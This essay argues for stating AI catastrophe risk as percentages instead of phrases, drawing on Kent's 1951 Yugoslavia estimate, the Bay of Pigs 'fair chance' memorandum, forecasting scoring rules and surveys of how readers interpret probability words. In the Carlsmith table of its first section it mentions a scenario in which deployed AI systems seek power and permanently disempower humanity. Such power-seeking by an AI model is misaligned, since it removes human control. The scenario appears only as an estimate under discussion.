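# Misread probability words and the case for stating AI risk in numbers

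## What is the argument for stating AI risk in numbers?

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale. They express how likely that is with either a verbal probability phrase, such as "unlikely" or "a fair chance", or a percentage, which people in the field informally call their p(doom). A p(doom) refers to different events and deadlines from speaker to speaker. The usual argument for percentages is that people read the same phrase very differently. Intelligence analysts worried about this problem decades before anyone raised it about AI.

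Readers can take the same worded claim about risk to mean very different probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, concluded that there is a "disturbingly substantive risk" that people now alive, or their children, will see AI systems permanently take power from humanity. One reader may think a 1% risk fits that description, since nobody would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. Another may take the phrase to mean a bit less than even odds, say 40%. Both readings are reasonable English. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5% by 2070, which he raised to above 10% in May 2022. When he tried low and high values for each step of his argument, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%. He got that range by varying his own inputs, not by surveying readers, but he could have used the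 same phrase for either end of it.

### Probability for an event that happens at most once

The familiar kind of probability comes from counting. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone can check this by drawing repeatedly. Insurers and safety agencies similarly estimate risks by counting past events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States at 1 in 3.5 million, based on the rate from 1970 to 2007.

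There are no past civilisations known to have built advanced AI, so nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting how often one happened. The number has to be a subjective probability, which measures from 0 to 1 (0% to 100%) how strongly a person expects an event, with or without data on similar events. Mellers and colleagues also use subjective probabilities for events such as a war with North Korea or a Greek exit from the euro. They acknowledge that this practice is controversial and cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the sceptics. Others reply that every event is unique in some respect, so even counting depends on which events one chooses to group together.

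One way to define such a number is with a bet. Someone who gives an event a 20% probability should consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. This works well for elections but badly for human extinction, because no one who bet on extinction could collect the payout.

A subjective probability describes a person's own state of mind, but it can still be wrong in some important sense. The online essay *Probabilities are not the right concept* gives the example of a man who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room.

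A subjective probability also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with coins in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin you suspect is biased in a direction you don't know, and for an unknown process whose results a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you how. You know very different amounts about these three cases, so the probabilities differ in resilience, which is how little you would expect them to change with more evidence. Alexander thinks anyone who wants to know how resilient a probability is can ask, as one would ask a philosopher and a teenager who both say "I'm not sure" how long each had thought about it.

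### How to score a forecaster

A single forecast shows very little about the forecaster. If she gives an event a 70% chance, neither result proves her wrong, because she allowed for both. Many forecasts together can show her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose she gives 70% to fifty separate events. If thirty-five of them (70%) happen, her calibration at that level is perfect, but if only twenty-five happen, she should have been saying 50%.

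Forecasts can be well calibrated but useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Forecasting tournaments therefore use scoring rules, which also reward forecasters for moving towards 0% or 100% when the evidence justifies it.

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. For a forecast of 60%:

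- if the event happens, (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16
- if it does not, (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36

Mellers and colleagues consider a forecast that Bashar al-Assad had a 60% chance of still being Syria's president at the end of 2016. They give it a score of 0.16 if he stayed and 0.36 if he left. These scores use the squared gap between forecast and result for one outcome. The formula they print adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, staying and leaving, which would double the scores to 0.32 and 0.72. On the single-outcome version, someone who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25.

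Under this rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 60% and says 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 90% to sound decisive, it is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. Saying 50% to be safe is also slightly worse, at 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, a 60% forecast earns −0.51 if the event happens and −0.92 if it does not, and scores closer to zero are better. As with the other rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat confident errors.

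| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 40% | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

Two forecasters who gave 1% and 0.1% to a disaster that then happened would get almost the same Brier score. Their logarithmic scores would be far apart, and a forecaster who had said 0% would get minus infinity. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for rare disasters, where people may disagree over whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Neither rule will settle anyone's p(doom), because if the disaster happens there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. The rules help indirectly, because researchers can use them on ordinary questions to find out how much information a forecaster's numbers carry.

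### The argument in five steps

1. People read verbal probability phrases very differently.
2. Official scales do not remove the spread. (An official scale is a published table that fixes a numerical range for each probability phrase, as intelligence agencies and the UN climate panel use.)
3. Rounding a probability to a phrase or a wide band discards information that forecasters have.
4. Worded statements of AI risk therefore hide differences that matter for policy.
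5. So those who hold a view about AI risk should give a number.

The argument begins with its oldest claim, that people read the same probability word differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, complained of this in a 1964 essay, and psychologists have since measured it. Mellers and colleagues cite a result in which even the middle half of people's answers for the word "possible" spanned 43 percentage points.

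The second step of the argument addresses an obvious objection, that we could keep the words and publish a dictionary. The US National Intelligence Council recommended one in 2015, with seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certainly", each tied to a range of percentages. If readers keep using their own meanings with the table in front of them, the dictionary has not prevented misreading.

The third step doesn't depend on the first two. Even if everyone agreed on what "unlikely" meant, a forecaster with good grounds for saying 5% rather than 25% would lose that difference by writing "unlikely". Whether forecasters can make distinctions that fine is an empirical question, and the main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won the forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Rounding the probabilities of the team's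 best forecasters made their scores worse.

For the fourth step, suppose a minister must decide whether to delay a new class of AI system. The delay would come at great cost, and she thinks it worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is above 5%. Two advisers tell her the risk is "serious", but one means 1% and the other means 40%. She believes they agree, although the 1% estimate is below her threshold and the adviser who holds it should be advising against the delay.

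The fifth step does not quite follow from the other four, which list the defects of words but not those of numbers. The argument also has to assume that a number does not mislead its audience as badly in some other way. Dean Valentine, a writer on the forum LessWrong, doubts this when the audience is the general public. But Valentine (2026) concedes the basic point about words in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*. One alternative he offers researchers is to say that there is "a small but serious chance that AI kills everyone", and he notes that this loses the actual estimate.

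### Who has applied it to AI

Several writers on AI and existential risk (risk to humanity's whole long-term potential) have argued in print for stating the risk in numbers. The bluntest is the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that "a grave risk of human extinction" could mean anything from 1% to 99%, and that such statements add more confusion than clarity. He reports no measurement behind that range, and the top end seems too high, since a writer who was nearly certain of extinction would probably not call it a risk. In the chapter where he sets out his estimates, he gives a milder example, "highly unlikely", which some people take as one in four and others as one in 50. He adds that the phrase also implies a danger is small enough to ignore, which is bad advice when there is a one in 50 chance of humanity ending.

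Ord also wanted numbers because a book covering many risks has to compare them. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) went through his estimates with him in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. For the next hundred years, he put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million. He said it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write the whole book in qualitative terms, because "serious" also describes the roughly one in a million risk of dying on a drive to the shops, for which people sensibly wear a seat belt. He reached his AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

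Stating a number also gives critics a specific claim to dispute. In *The Precipice*, Ord suspects that some people avoid figures because they prefer the "cloak of vagueness", and says he would love to be pinned down. Carlsmith cites Ord on the harm of vague risk assessments and also prefers rough probabilities to phrases like "significant risk". He wants to communicate his best guesses and make disagreement productive. He splits his argument about AI risk into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

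| Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at bearable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways yet look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
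| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader can identify exactly where she disagrees and calculate how much that changes the total. If she accepts every row except the third, where she thinks 10% is more reasonable than 40%, her total falls to about 1.3%. If Carlsmith had written "likely" or "quite possible" in each row, she could have objected to the third row, but she could not have calculated how much her objection changed the conclusion.

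Alexander focuses more on how finely a scale can distinguish probabilities. He imagines an expert who thinks a Mars landing by 2050 is unlikely, reaching Pluto by then is very unlikely, and reaching the Andromeda galaxy is so much less likely that it needs yet another phrase. Speakers who keep adding phrases end up recreating a percentage scale in words that nobody can interpret. "Likely" and "unlikely" give a speaker two options, adding "very" and "somewhat" gives four, and whole percentages give a hundred. He answers the complaint that percentages are falsely precise by saying that studies find people who use probabilities are often well calibrated.

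He then turns to AI, about which people know far less than they do about rockets. He accepts that they should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but still thinks a probability is the best way to report a lightly held opinion. He says a person who knows nothing should put the chance that AI destroys the world at 50%, and anyone who finds that absurd must know something, such as that most technologies do not destroy the world. This is the weakest part of his argument, because if total ignorance means equal odds, the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. "AI destroys the world or it doesn't" gives 50%, while "AI destroys the world, transforms it or leaves it much as it is" gives 33%. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the 50%, because people do know things that bear on the question, and once they have weighed them, they can report their view as a percentage.

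### What the argument does not claim

The five steps don't imply that any particular number is right, and the people who make the argument are careful about this. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* collects some of Ord's warnings, including that readers should not take his numbers as completely objective and that he means them to show only the right order of magnitude. On a generous reading, his 1 in 10 for AI covers anything from about 3% to about 30%. That is vague, but it still rules out 1 in 1,000, which "a serious risk" does not. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not expect the evidence in his book to compel anyone to accept his figures. Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" and admits that his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind. Alexander does not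 regard naming a number as a claim to expertise.

All of this concerns how to report a belief, not whether the belief is well founded, and readers can easily mistake a clearly stated belief for a well-founded one. Someone who makes up a figure of 37% and announces it satisfies the fifth step, while a researcher who has years of evidence but will only say "significant" does not, even though her belief may be much better founded.

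## What happened with "serious possibility" in 1951 and "fair chance" in 1961?

Writers who argue that people misread probability words usually tell one of two stories from Washington. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and the officials who read this took it to mean much lower odds than one of the analysts intended. In 1961, the country's military chiefs gave a plan to invade Cuba a "fair chance" of success, and President Kennedy supposedly mistook a warning for an endorsement. The evidence for the Yugoslavia story is good, but the evidence for the Cuban one is much weaker than its popularity suggests.

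### The Yugoslavia estimate

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates issued a paper on whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgement was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that several agencies sent written contributions and about twenty specialists worked on the paper's draft. The Board of National Estimates, on which Kent sat, then settled a nearly final text, and a committee under the director of central intelligence approved it.

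A few days later Kent was talking with the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, who were probably the paper's most important readers. The chairman asked what odds the authors had meant by "serious possibility". Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other members of the Board what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. Nearly everyone had a different answer. The lowest was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

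Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, found this worse than the first discovery. An office can expect its customers to misunderstand it sometimes, but the Board members had worked on the sentence together and issued it as their common view. None of them had noticed that one member thought an attack four times as likely as another did. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the Board had spent five months appearing to agree "with no real agreement at all".

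That spread may have arisen because the members attached different meanings to "serious possibility", or because they all used it loosely, for anything worth a policymaker's worry, and disagreed about what Stalin would do. Kent's figures don't distinguish between these explanations. An agreed list of definitions would have fixed the first problem. To address the second, the Board needed to argue about Yugoslavia, which was its job, but it never did because everyone could accept the phrase.

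Kent published this account thirteen years after the event, and the only figure he attaches a name to is his own. Still, he took part in the conversations, and he asked his colleagues what odds they had meant soon after they approved the sentence, before anyone knew whether an invasion would come. None came in 1951, but that doesn't show who was right, since even the member who put the odds of an invasion at 80 to 20 had allowed a 20 percent chance that there would be none.

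### Kent's table of odds

Kent and Foster decided to tie phrases to numbers. They first attached odds to eleven phrases that seemed to express eleven degrees of likelihood, but quickly saw two problems. Intelligence evidence was too inexact to justify such fine distinctions, and even if an analyst did arrive at exact odds, no phrase could convey them exactly to a reader. So they started again from the numbers and allowed themselves only five grades.

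| Phrase | Central figure | Give or take about | Resulting band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | 2–12% |

The bands don't cover the whole scale. They leave a small gap between 60% and 63% and a larger one between 12% and 20%, so an analyst who put the chance of an attack at 15% had no phrase for it. The same analyst could still have written that peace was "probable", because 85% does fall in a band.

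Kent, who devised the scale, also gives the word "unlikely" two central values in a single essay. He tells readers of intelligence papers that it means a chance of about one in four, but later lists it as a synonym for "probably not", which the table centres on 30%. This isn't a flat contradiction, because 25% lies within the band for "probably not".

In a footnote, Kent considers an analyst who thinks there is a 30% chance of something important. Kent calls such a chance "highly significant", but an analyst following the table would write "unlikely", which Kent concedes would probably sound much more negative than the analyst intended. He recommends using a few more words. The problem is worse for lower probabilities. Under the same table, Toby Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for an AI catastrophe would become "almost certainly not".

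Kent wanted a short list of phrases with numbers attached, though people now cite him in support of percentages. He thought even eleven grades implied more precision than the evidence allowed. His essay therefore supports the claim that people read probability words differently but, if anything, counts against the claim that rounding throws away information. He had no scored forecasts to check the second claim. If Kent and his colleague had used his table in 1951, they would have had to argue, because his 65% is "probable" and his colleague's 20% is "probably not", and they could hardly both have signed the same sentence.

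### When to write only "possible"

Kent thought the Board's decision to put "serious" in front of "possibility" was a more basic mistake than choosing a vague phrase. He reserved the word "possible" for events that analysts judged neither certain nor impossible but had no evidence to place anywhere in between, and his first rule was that nobody should modify it. A reader who saw the word on its own would know that the matter was important and that the analysts could not give odds, and might then make some contingency plans. Kent adds that this won't work on readers who have stopped paying attention to the word after seeing it applied to many trivial matters.

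Kent explains the distinction with a horse race. Any of ten horses could possibly win, even one with three legs, but the odds against that one are overwhelming, and a tipster who said only "possible" would be holding back what he knew. "Serious possibility" has the opposite problem, because "serious" hints at the odds when "possibility" is supposed to give none. The Yugoslavia sentence has both problems, since it begins by calling it "impossible to determine" which course the Kremlin was likely to adopt, then hints at how likely one course was.

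Kent half admits the rule's obvious weakness. In ordinary speech "possible" often means fairly low odds, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%, so a reader who hasn't learned his special sense will take the bare word as an estimate. People who accept subjective probabilities would raise a different objection, that the analyst can always give a number and add that it has little resilience. The same dispute arises over AI catastrophe.

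Kent's customers wouldn't accept a refusal either. If analysts replied that something was impossible to estimate, officials asked what the analysts were paid for, or threatened to take the question to people who knew less. The office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that nobody had built yet. The analysts worried that someone would separate the tables from the caveats, so they printed a warning in red across the tables.

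### The poets

Some offices pasted the table on the wall, and a retired intelligence officer put a version of it in a book. But several fairly important people never bothered to learn what it was about, and many others laughed at it. Foster soon left. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his colleagues individually.

Sherman Kent disparagingly called his most thoughtful opponents "poets". They believed that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and that trying to do better is futile. One told him that he was like a sociologist, using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision".

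The poets also defended some of the phrases Kent most disliked. One was "may well", as in "Khrushchev may well have had this in mind". They thought it conveyed something that "may" alone would lose, when the writer lacked the evidence for "probably". Kent replied that the phrase was a fudge because it suggested odds without stating them. The poets invited him to write something himself without fudging.

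The poets' best argument was that there are probably as many poets among the readers of estimates as among the writers, and that a poetic reader will miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the author chose it. Kent admitted this was true and said he deplored it. If the poets were right, fixing the writers' vocabulary would leave much of the misreading in place. Researchers have since tested this on modern official scales.

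Even Kent's allies used the words inconsistently. Photo-interpreters had carefully defined their terms, but their "possible" matched his "probable" and their "probable" matched his "almost certain". Writers also piled up qualifiers. Read literally, "we believe it likely" means a 75% chance of a 75% chance, or about 56%. Kent ruled that only "likely" should count. He also asked who would tell the director of central intelligence that a phrase he had just written was not on the list.

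Kent suspected that some of the vagueness was deliberate, or nearly so, and a table of definitions does little to fix that kind. He wrote that analysts hate committing themselves on hard questions, so they look for an expression that sounds definite but leaves them free of responsibility. "Serious possibility" was one of his examples.

### The usual version of the Cuban story

*Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, an article by the forecasting company Good Judgment, gives a typical account. In it, Kennedy asks the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whether a CIA plan to topple Fidel Castro will succeed, and they tell him it has a "fair chance". The adviser who wrote those words later says he meant only 25%, but Kennedy takes them as more encouraging and approves an invasion that ends in disaster. When the company asked people at one of its workshops what "fair chance" meant,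 their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

Friedman's *War and Chance* (2019) draws on more documents and gives the more familiar figure of about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who had reviewed the CIA's plan for the Chiefs, was responsible for the phrase. He later said he had meant "fair" as a warning, the way a C is a "fair" mark on a test. Some fifteen years after the invasion, he told the journalist Peter Wyden, in an interview for *Bay of Pigs* (1979), that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at roughly three in ten. It still bothered Gray that he had not insisted on figures.

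Friedman compares the Chiefs' advice to a Rorschach test because officials could read their existing views into it. CIA officials quoted the "fair chance" in their own papers as support for the invasion. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, said in May 1961 that he had understood the plan "should have accomplished the mission". If Gray remembered correctly, he had faced the difficulty Kent described in his footnote. "Unlikely" would have sounded too negative for an important 30% chance, but "fair chance" sounded too positive.

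### The memorandum itself

The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent their evaluation to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, on 3 February 1961 and proposed passing copies to the CIA. The phrase "fair chance" came at the end of this long staff paper, after sixteen other conclusions, and was not a spoken reply to the president. The printed text contains no percentage for the plan's success.

Much of the paper is encouraging. The Chiefs thought the air attacks should succeed if they achieved surprise and the CIA was right about Castro's air defences, and that the landing should succeed even against light opposition. Their overall judgment was a "favorable assessment" of the likelihood of initial military success, subject to the problems they had listed.

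Those problems were serious. The landing force had received no amphibious training. Only 18 of its 826 ground troops worked in logistics, and the Chiefs called the supply arrangements "marginal at best". They judged the men's fighting quality from second- and third-hand reports. Above all, they said ultimate success would depend on "a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces". Without one or the other, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead.

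The Chiefs then wrote that, despite the shortcomings, the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" and could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow even if it fell short at first. They used "fair chance" once more in the supporting discussion, about the narrower aim of holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and set off uprisings.

Readers therefore had much more to go on than the words "fair chance", and the surrounding text gave them reasons for both approval and doubt. "Despite the shortcomings" suggests that good news will follow, as does the clause about a partial failure still being useful, so it was natural to read the sentence as cautious approval. But a careful reader could also see that the approval depended on an uprising, which soldiers had no special ability to predict.

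Nobody had told Kent's Board about the invasion. But a week before the Chiefs' memorandum, the Board told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that Castro's position would probably grow stronger, according to a chronology that the A-Mark Foundation quotes. It also argued against the idea that Cubans were eager to rise against him.

Even if the Chiefs did mean three in ten, they were estimating the odds of a different invasion from the one that took place. Their memorandum concerned a landing near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where a beaten force might join the guerrillas. In March Kennedy rejected that plan as too spectacular, and the CIA moved the landing about a hundred miles west to a swampy coast at the Bay of Pigs. The Chiefs preferred Trinidad to the new site. The Cuba Study Group (1961), which investigated the failure under General Maxwell Taylor, found that some senior civilians,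 including McNamara, seemed to have overlooked this.

### How good is the evidence that anyone misread it?

Gray's recollection is the only source for the 30% figure, and he gave it long after the invasion had failed, when he had an obvious reason to remember his wording as a warning. That doesn't mean he lied. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom 1998) reports that his committee had given the Chiefs a rather pessimistic assessment and that its doubts were toned down in the final paper. Gray said the committee had expected others to take "a fair chance" as "not too good".

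Records from 1961 fit Gray's account less well. He attended a meeting of the Study Group within weeks of the landing. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of that meeting, someone, probably Gray, recalls the Chiefs saying that the invasion force had "a reasonable chance" of establishing itself ashore and that ultimate success would depend on uprisings. The memorandum doesn't mention three in ten. In June the Study Group wrote that the Chiefs had "supported" the Trinidad plan as one with a fair chance of success. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, was one of the four members who agreed to that text, and he was also one of the Joint Chiefs who had issued the evaluation. A person can support a plan that has a 30% chance, but Burke doesn't seem to have thought of the phrase as a warning that others had missed.

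McNamara's account poses another problem for the usual version. Friedman cites a May 1961 record in which McNamara says that he had known the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work, but that he had still considered it the best opportunity the United States would get to overthrow Castro. This too is a recollection from after the failure, though only weeks after. If it is accurate, McNamara, to whom the Chiefs addressed the memorandum, understood it as Gray intended and favoured going ahead anyway.

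Kennedy later complained that the Chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work". Friedman reasonably concludes that Kennedy believed they had endorsed the plan. But Kennedy was complaining about their behaviour in meetings, not the wording of the staff paper, so he could have formed the same impression even if Gray had never written "fair chance".

### Why Kennedy went ahead

Historians have found many other reasons for the decision. The most practical was what Dulles called the "disposal problem". The CIA had assembled a force of Cuban exiles in Guatemala, whose president wanted them gone by the end of April. If Kennedy brought them to the United States, they would talk about what they had been doing. The CIA also warned that Castro would soon receive Soviet jets, and that a small landing would then be suicidal.

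Domestic politics also pushed Kennedy toward approving the invasion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion* explains his decision without mentioning "fair chance". Kennedy had attacked the previous administration for being too soft on communism, and if he cancelled its plan, his opponents would say the same of him. On this account, he never asked how likely the invasion was to fail, so it is hard to blame his decision on a badly worded answer.

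Kennedy also thought that failure would do little harm. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* records that when he discussed the Chiefs' evaluation on 8 February, he concentrated on the fallback plan for defeated invaders to slip into the mountains and fight as guerrillas, which made the proposal more palatable to him. At the Bay of Pigs the mountains were eighty miles away, and on 29 March Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, told him that a failed force would have to withdraw. Yet Bates and Rosenbloom report Kennedy saying in April that the men could "melt into the mountains". A president who believes that will accept a much lower chance of success than one who expects the whole force to be killed or captured.

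Kennedy also heard from people who vouched for the plan. Dulles told him that its prospects were better than those of the CIA's successful 1954 coup in Guatemala. Four days before the landing, a Marine colonel, Jack Hawkins, sent a glowing report on the exiles, and Robert Kennedy later called it the most influential paper in the decision.

Some officials did use numbers. Robert Kennedy recalled Bissell telling him that the chances of success were "about two out of three". That estimate was precise but far too optimistic. Three officers whom the Chiefs sent to Guatemala in February put the odds against achieving surprise at about 85 to 15, and the air evaluation held that the attack would fail without surprise. Together, these findings imply a chance of success of at most about 15%. The Study Group records that the Chiefs approved the officers' report in March and still told McNamara that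 the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success". It is unclear whether President Kennedy ever saw the 85 to 15 estimate.

A figure of 30% in the February memorandum might still have made a difference by giving doubters something to quote. But Bates and Rosenbloom think the Chiefs held back because the operation belonged to the CIA and volunteering criticism seemed impertinent to them. Officers who felt that way might have left the number out or written a more favorable one.

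### What the two episodes can prove

The Yugoslavia story is the better evidence. Kent helped write the estimate, a principal reader told him directly how he had taken the phrase, and Kent checked with his colleagues soon afterwards. He found that they had disagreed about its meaning without noticing, though they had every opportunity to. For Cuba, the wording is documented, but we know what it was meant to convey only from Gray's memory. The usual story also assumes that the phrase led Kennedy to his decision, which the records don't show.

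These two cases can't show how often people misread probability words. Kent wrote about the one estimate that happened to come up in conversation, and "fair chance" became famous because the invasion failed. People don't retell the times an analyst wrote "probably" and the reader understood. Measuring how common the problem is requires giving many people the same phrases and asking each of them for a number, as David Wark did in a survey that followed Kent's essay in the same journal.

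## How differently do people read the same phrase, and why?

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964) reported replies from 240 intelligence analysts and from 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The main part of the questionnaire listed 41 expressions without a surrounding sentence. For each one, respondents picked a probability from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or marked "Not Applicable" if they thought no number fit. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer and fewer than 20% marked it "Not Applicable".

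Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. Ninety-nine percent of the analysts put "almost certainly" within 10 points of 90%, and large majorities agreed that "probably" means about 75%, "likely" about 70% and "unlikely" about 20%. "Possibly", "might" and "believe" failed, as did "serious possibility", the phrase that had divided Kent's Board. Answers for "serious possibility" had two peaks and ran mainly from 25% to 95%. Only about half were within 10 points of the most common answer, 60%.

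Policy officers generally gave lower numbers than analysts, such as 80% rather than 90% for "highly likely". But their most common answer for "serious possibility" was 70%, higher than the analysts'. In 1951 the State Department's readers had taken that phrase to mean a much lower probability than Kent did, so a writer who adjusted for his readers based on that episode might have adjusted in the wrong direction.

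This standard of agreement was lenient. Two readers who took "probably" to mean 65% and 85% would both count towards the consensus. Wark also recorded any range as its midpoint. Someone who thought "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90%, as Kent did, was therefore recorded as answering 50%, the same as someone who meant even odds.

### Six decades of similar answers

Later studies of other groups found much the same result. In the 1970s about two dozen NATO officers, who were used to reading intelligence reports, put numbers on sentences containing probability phrases. According to Mauboussin and Mauboussin, in *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), the officers agreed on some phrases and differed widely on others. The psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom (1982) asked members of a professional forecasting organisation, who might have been expected to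 share a vocabulary, but their readings also varied widely.

The Mauboussins then surveyed 1,700 people from outside the intelligence world. Jason Collins's blog post *How likely is “likely”?* (2018) gives the range that held the middle 90% of answers for each phrase. The range was 55% to 90% for "likely", 20% to 80% for "real possibility", and 90% to 100% even for "always". Women tended to give higher numbers than men for the same phrase.

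For *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, mainly to test official scales. In a separate part of the study, 809 people gave a lowest, a best and a highest figure for what each of seven phrases meant to them. Their best figures averaged 75% for "likely" and 22% for "unlikely". Most had seen or been offered an official scale earlier in the session, but the researchers compared them with people who had not and found no sign that it had shifted their answers.

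The largest and newest collection of answers comes from an online quiz described in *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026). More than 5,000 people first compared pairs of phrases and then gave a number for each of 19 phrases in random order. *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026) calculates the medians and percentiles from the 5,174 sets of answers. The participants chose to take a quiz about probability words, and most were well educated and spoke English as a first language, so members of a random sample of the public would probably disagree more with one another.

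The table compares these answers with Wark's and with those in *Perception of Probability Words*, a survey in which the computer scientist Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider asked 123 of his social media contacts about the NATO phrases. His medians come from *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022). A dash means he did not ask about the phrase.

| Phrase | Wark, analysts: most common answer (main range) | Fagen-Ulmschneider: median | Kucharski: median (10th to 90th percentile) |
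|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (Wark: "almost certainly") | 90% (75–99%) | 95% | 95% (90–99%) |
| Probable (Wark: "probably") | 75% (50–90%) | 70% | 75% (60–85%) |
| Likely | 70% (83% of answers at 60–80%) | 70% | 75% (60–85%) |
| Serious possibility (Kucharski: "realistic possibility") | 60% (25–95%) | — | 60% (25–80%) |
| Possibly (Kucharski: "might happen") | 50% (10–80%) | — | 40% (15–60%) |
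| Unlikely | 20% (80% of answers at 10–30%) | 20% | 20% (5–30%) |

The typical answers have hardly changed since 1964. "Unlikely" is 20% in all three columns and "likely" is 70% or 75%, although the respondents were Cold War analysts in one survey and people on social media in another. Someone who writes "likely" can expect most readers to think of a number between 60% and 85%, so the claim that nobody knows what probability words mean is too strong.

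The claim holds much better for phrases built on "possibility". Wark's "serious possibility", the Mauboussins' "real possibility" and Kucharski's "realistic possibility" were put to different people decades apart, and each produced a range of at least 55 points. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports that "realistic possibility" had the highest variance of the 19 phrases. He also found that the spread mostly did not come from differences between groups. People aged 55 to 64 gave answers about 0.97 times as high as those aged 35 to 44. Americans gave answers about 1.03 times as high as those of otherwise similar British respondents, so a writer can't solve the problem by finding out which country her readers come from.

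"Possible" alone is even harder to interpret. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, gives it a range of 17% to 89% and an average of 42%. In 1990, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 earlier studies and found that the answers clustered near zero and near 50%, so an average of around 40% describes hardly any readers. Some seem to take the word to mean "we can't rule it out" and others "it could go either way".

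### A small spread in points can be a large one in odds

Researchers usually measure disagreement in percentage points, which understates how much people disagree about phrases for small probabilities. In Kucharski's data, the middle 80% of answers for "highly unlikely" run from 1% to 20%. That 19-point range is narrower than the 25-point range for "likely", but the top of it is 20 times the bottom, compared with 1.4 times for "likely". The range for "remote chance" is also 1% to 20%, and the range for "almost no chance" is 1% to 10%.

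Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can ignore the difference between a 1% and a 20% chance, but someone deciding whether to insure a house or delay a dangerous technology can't. Ord's guess about how differently people read "highly unlikely" is about right, and if anything cautious. Many published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe fall between 1% and 20%, so readers' interpretations of the phrases that fit them are close in percentage points but differ by large multiples.

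### Disagreement between readers and vagueness within one

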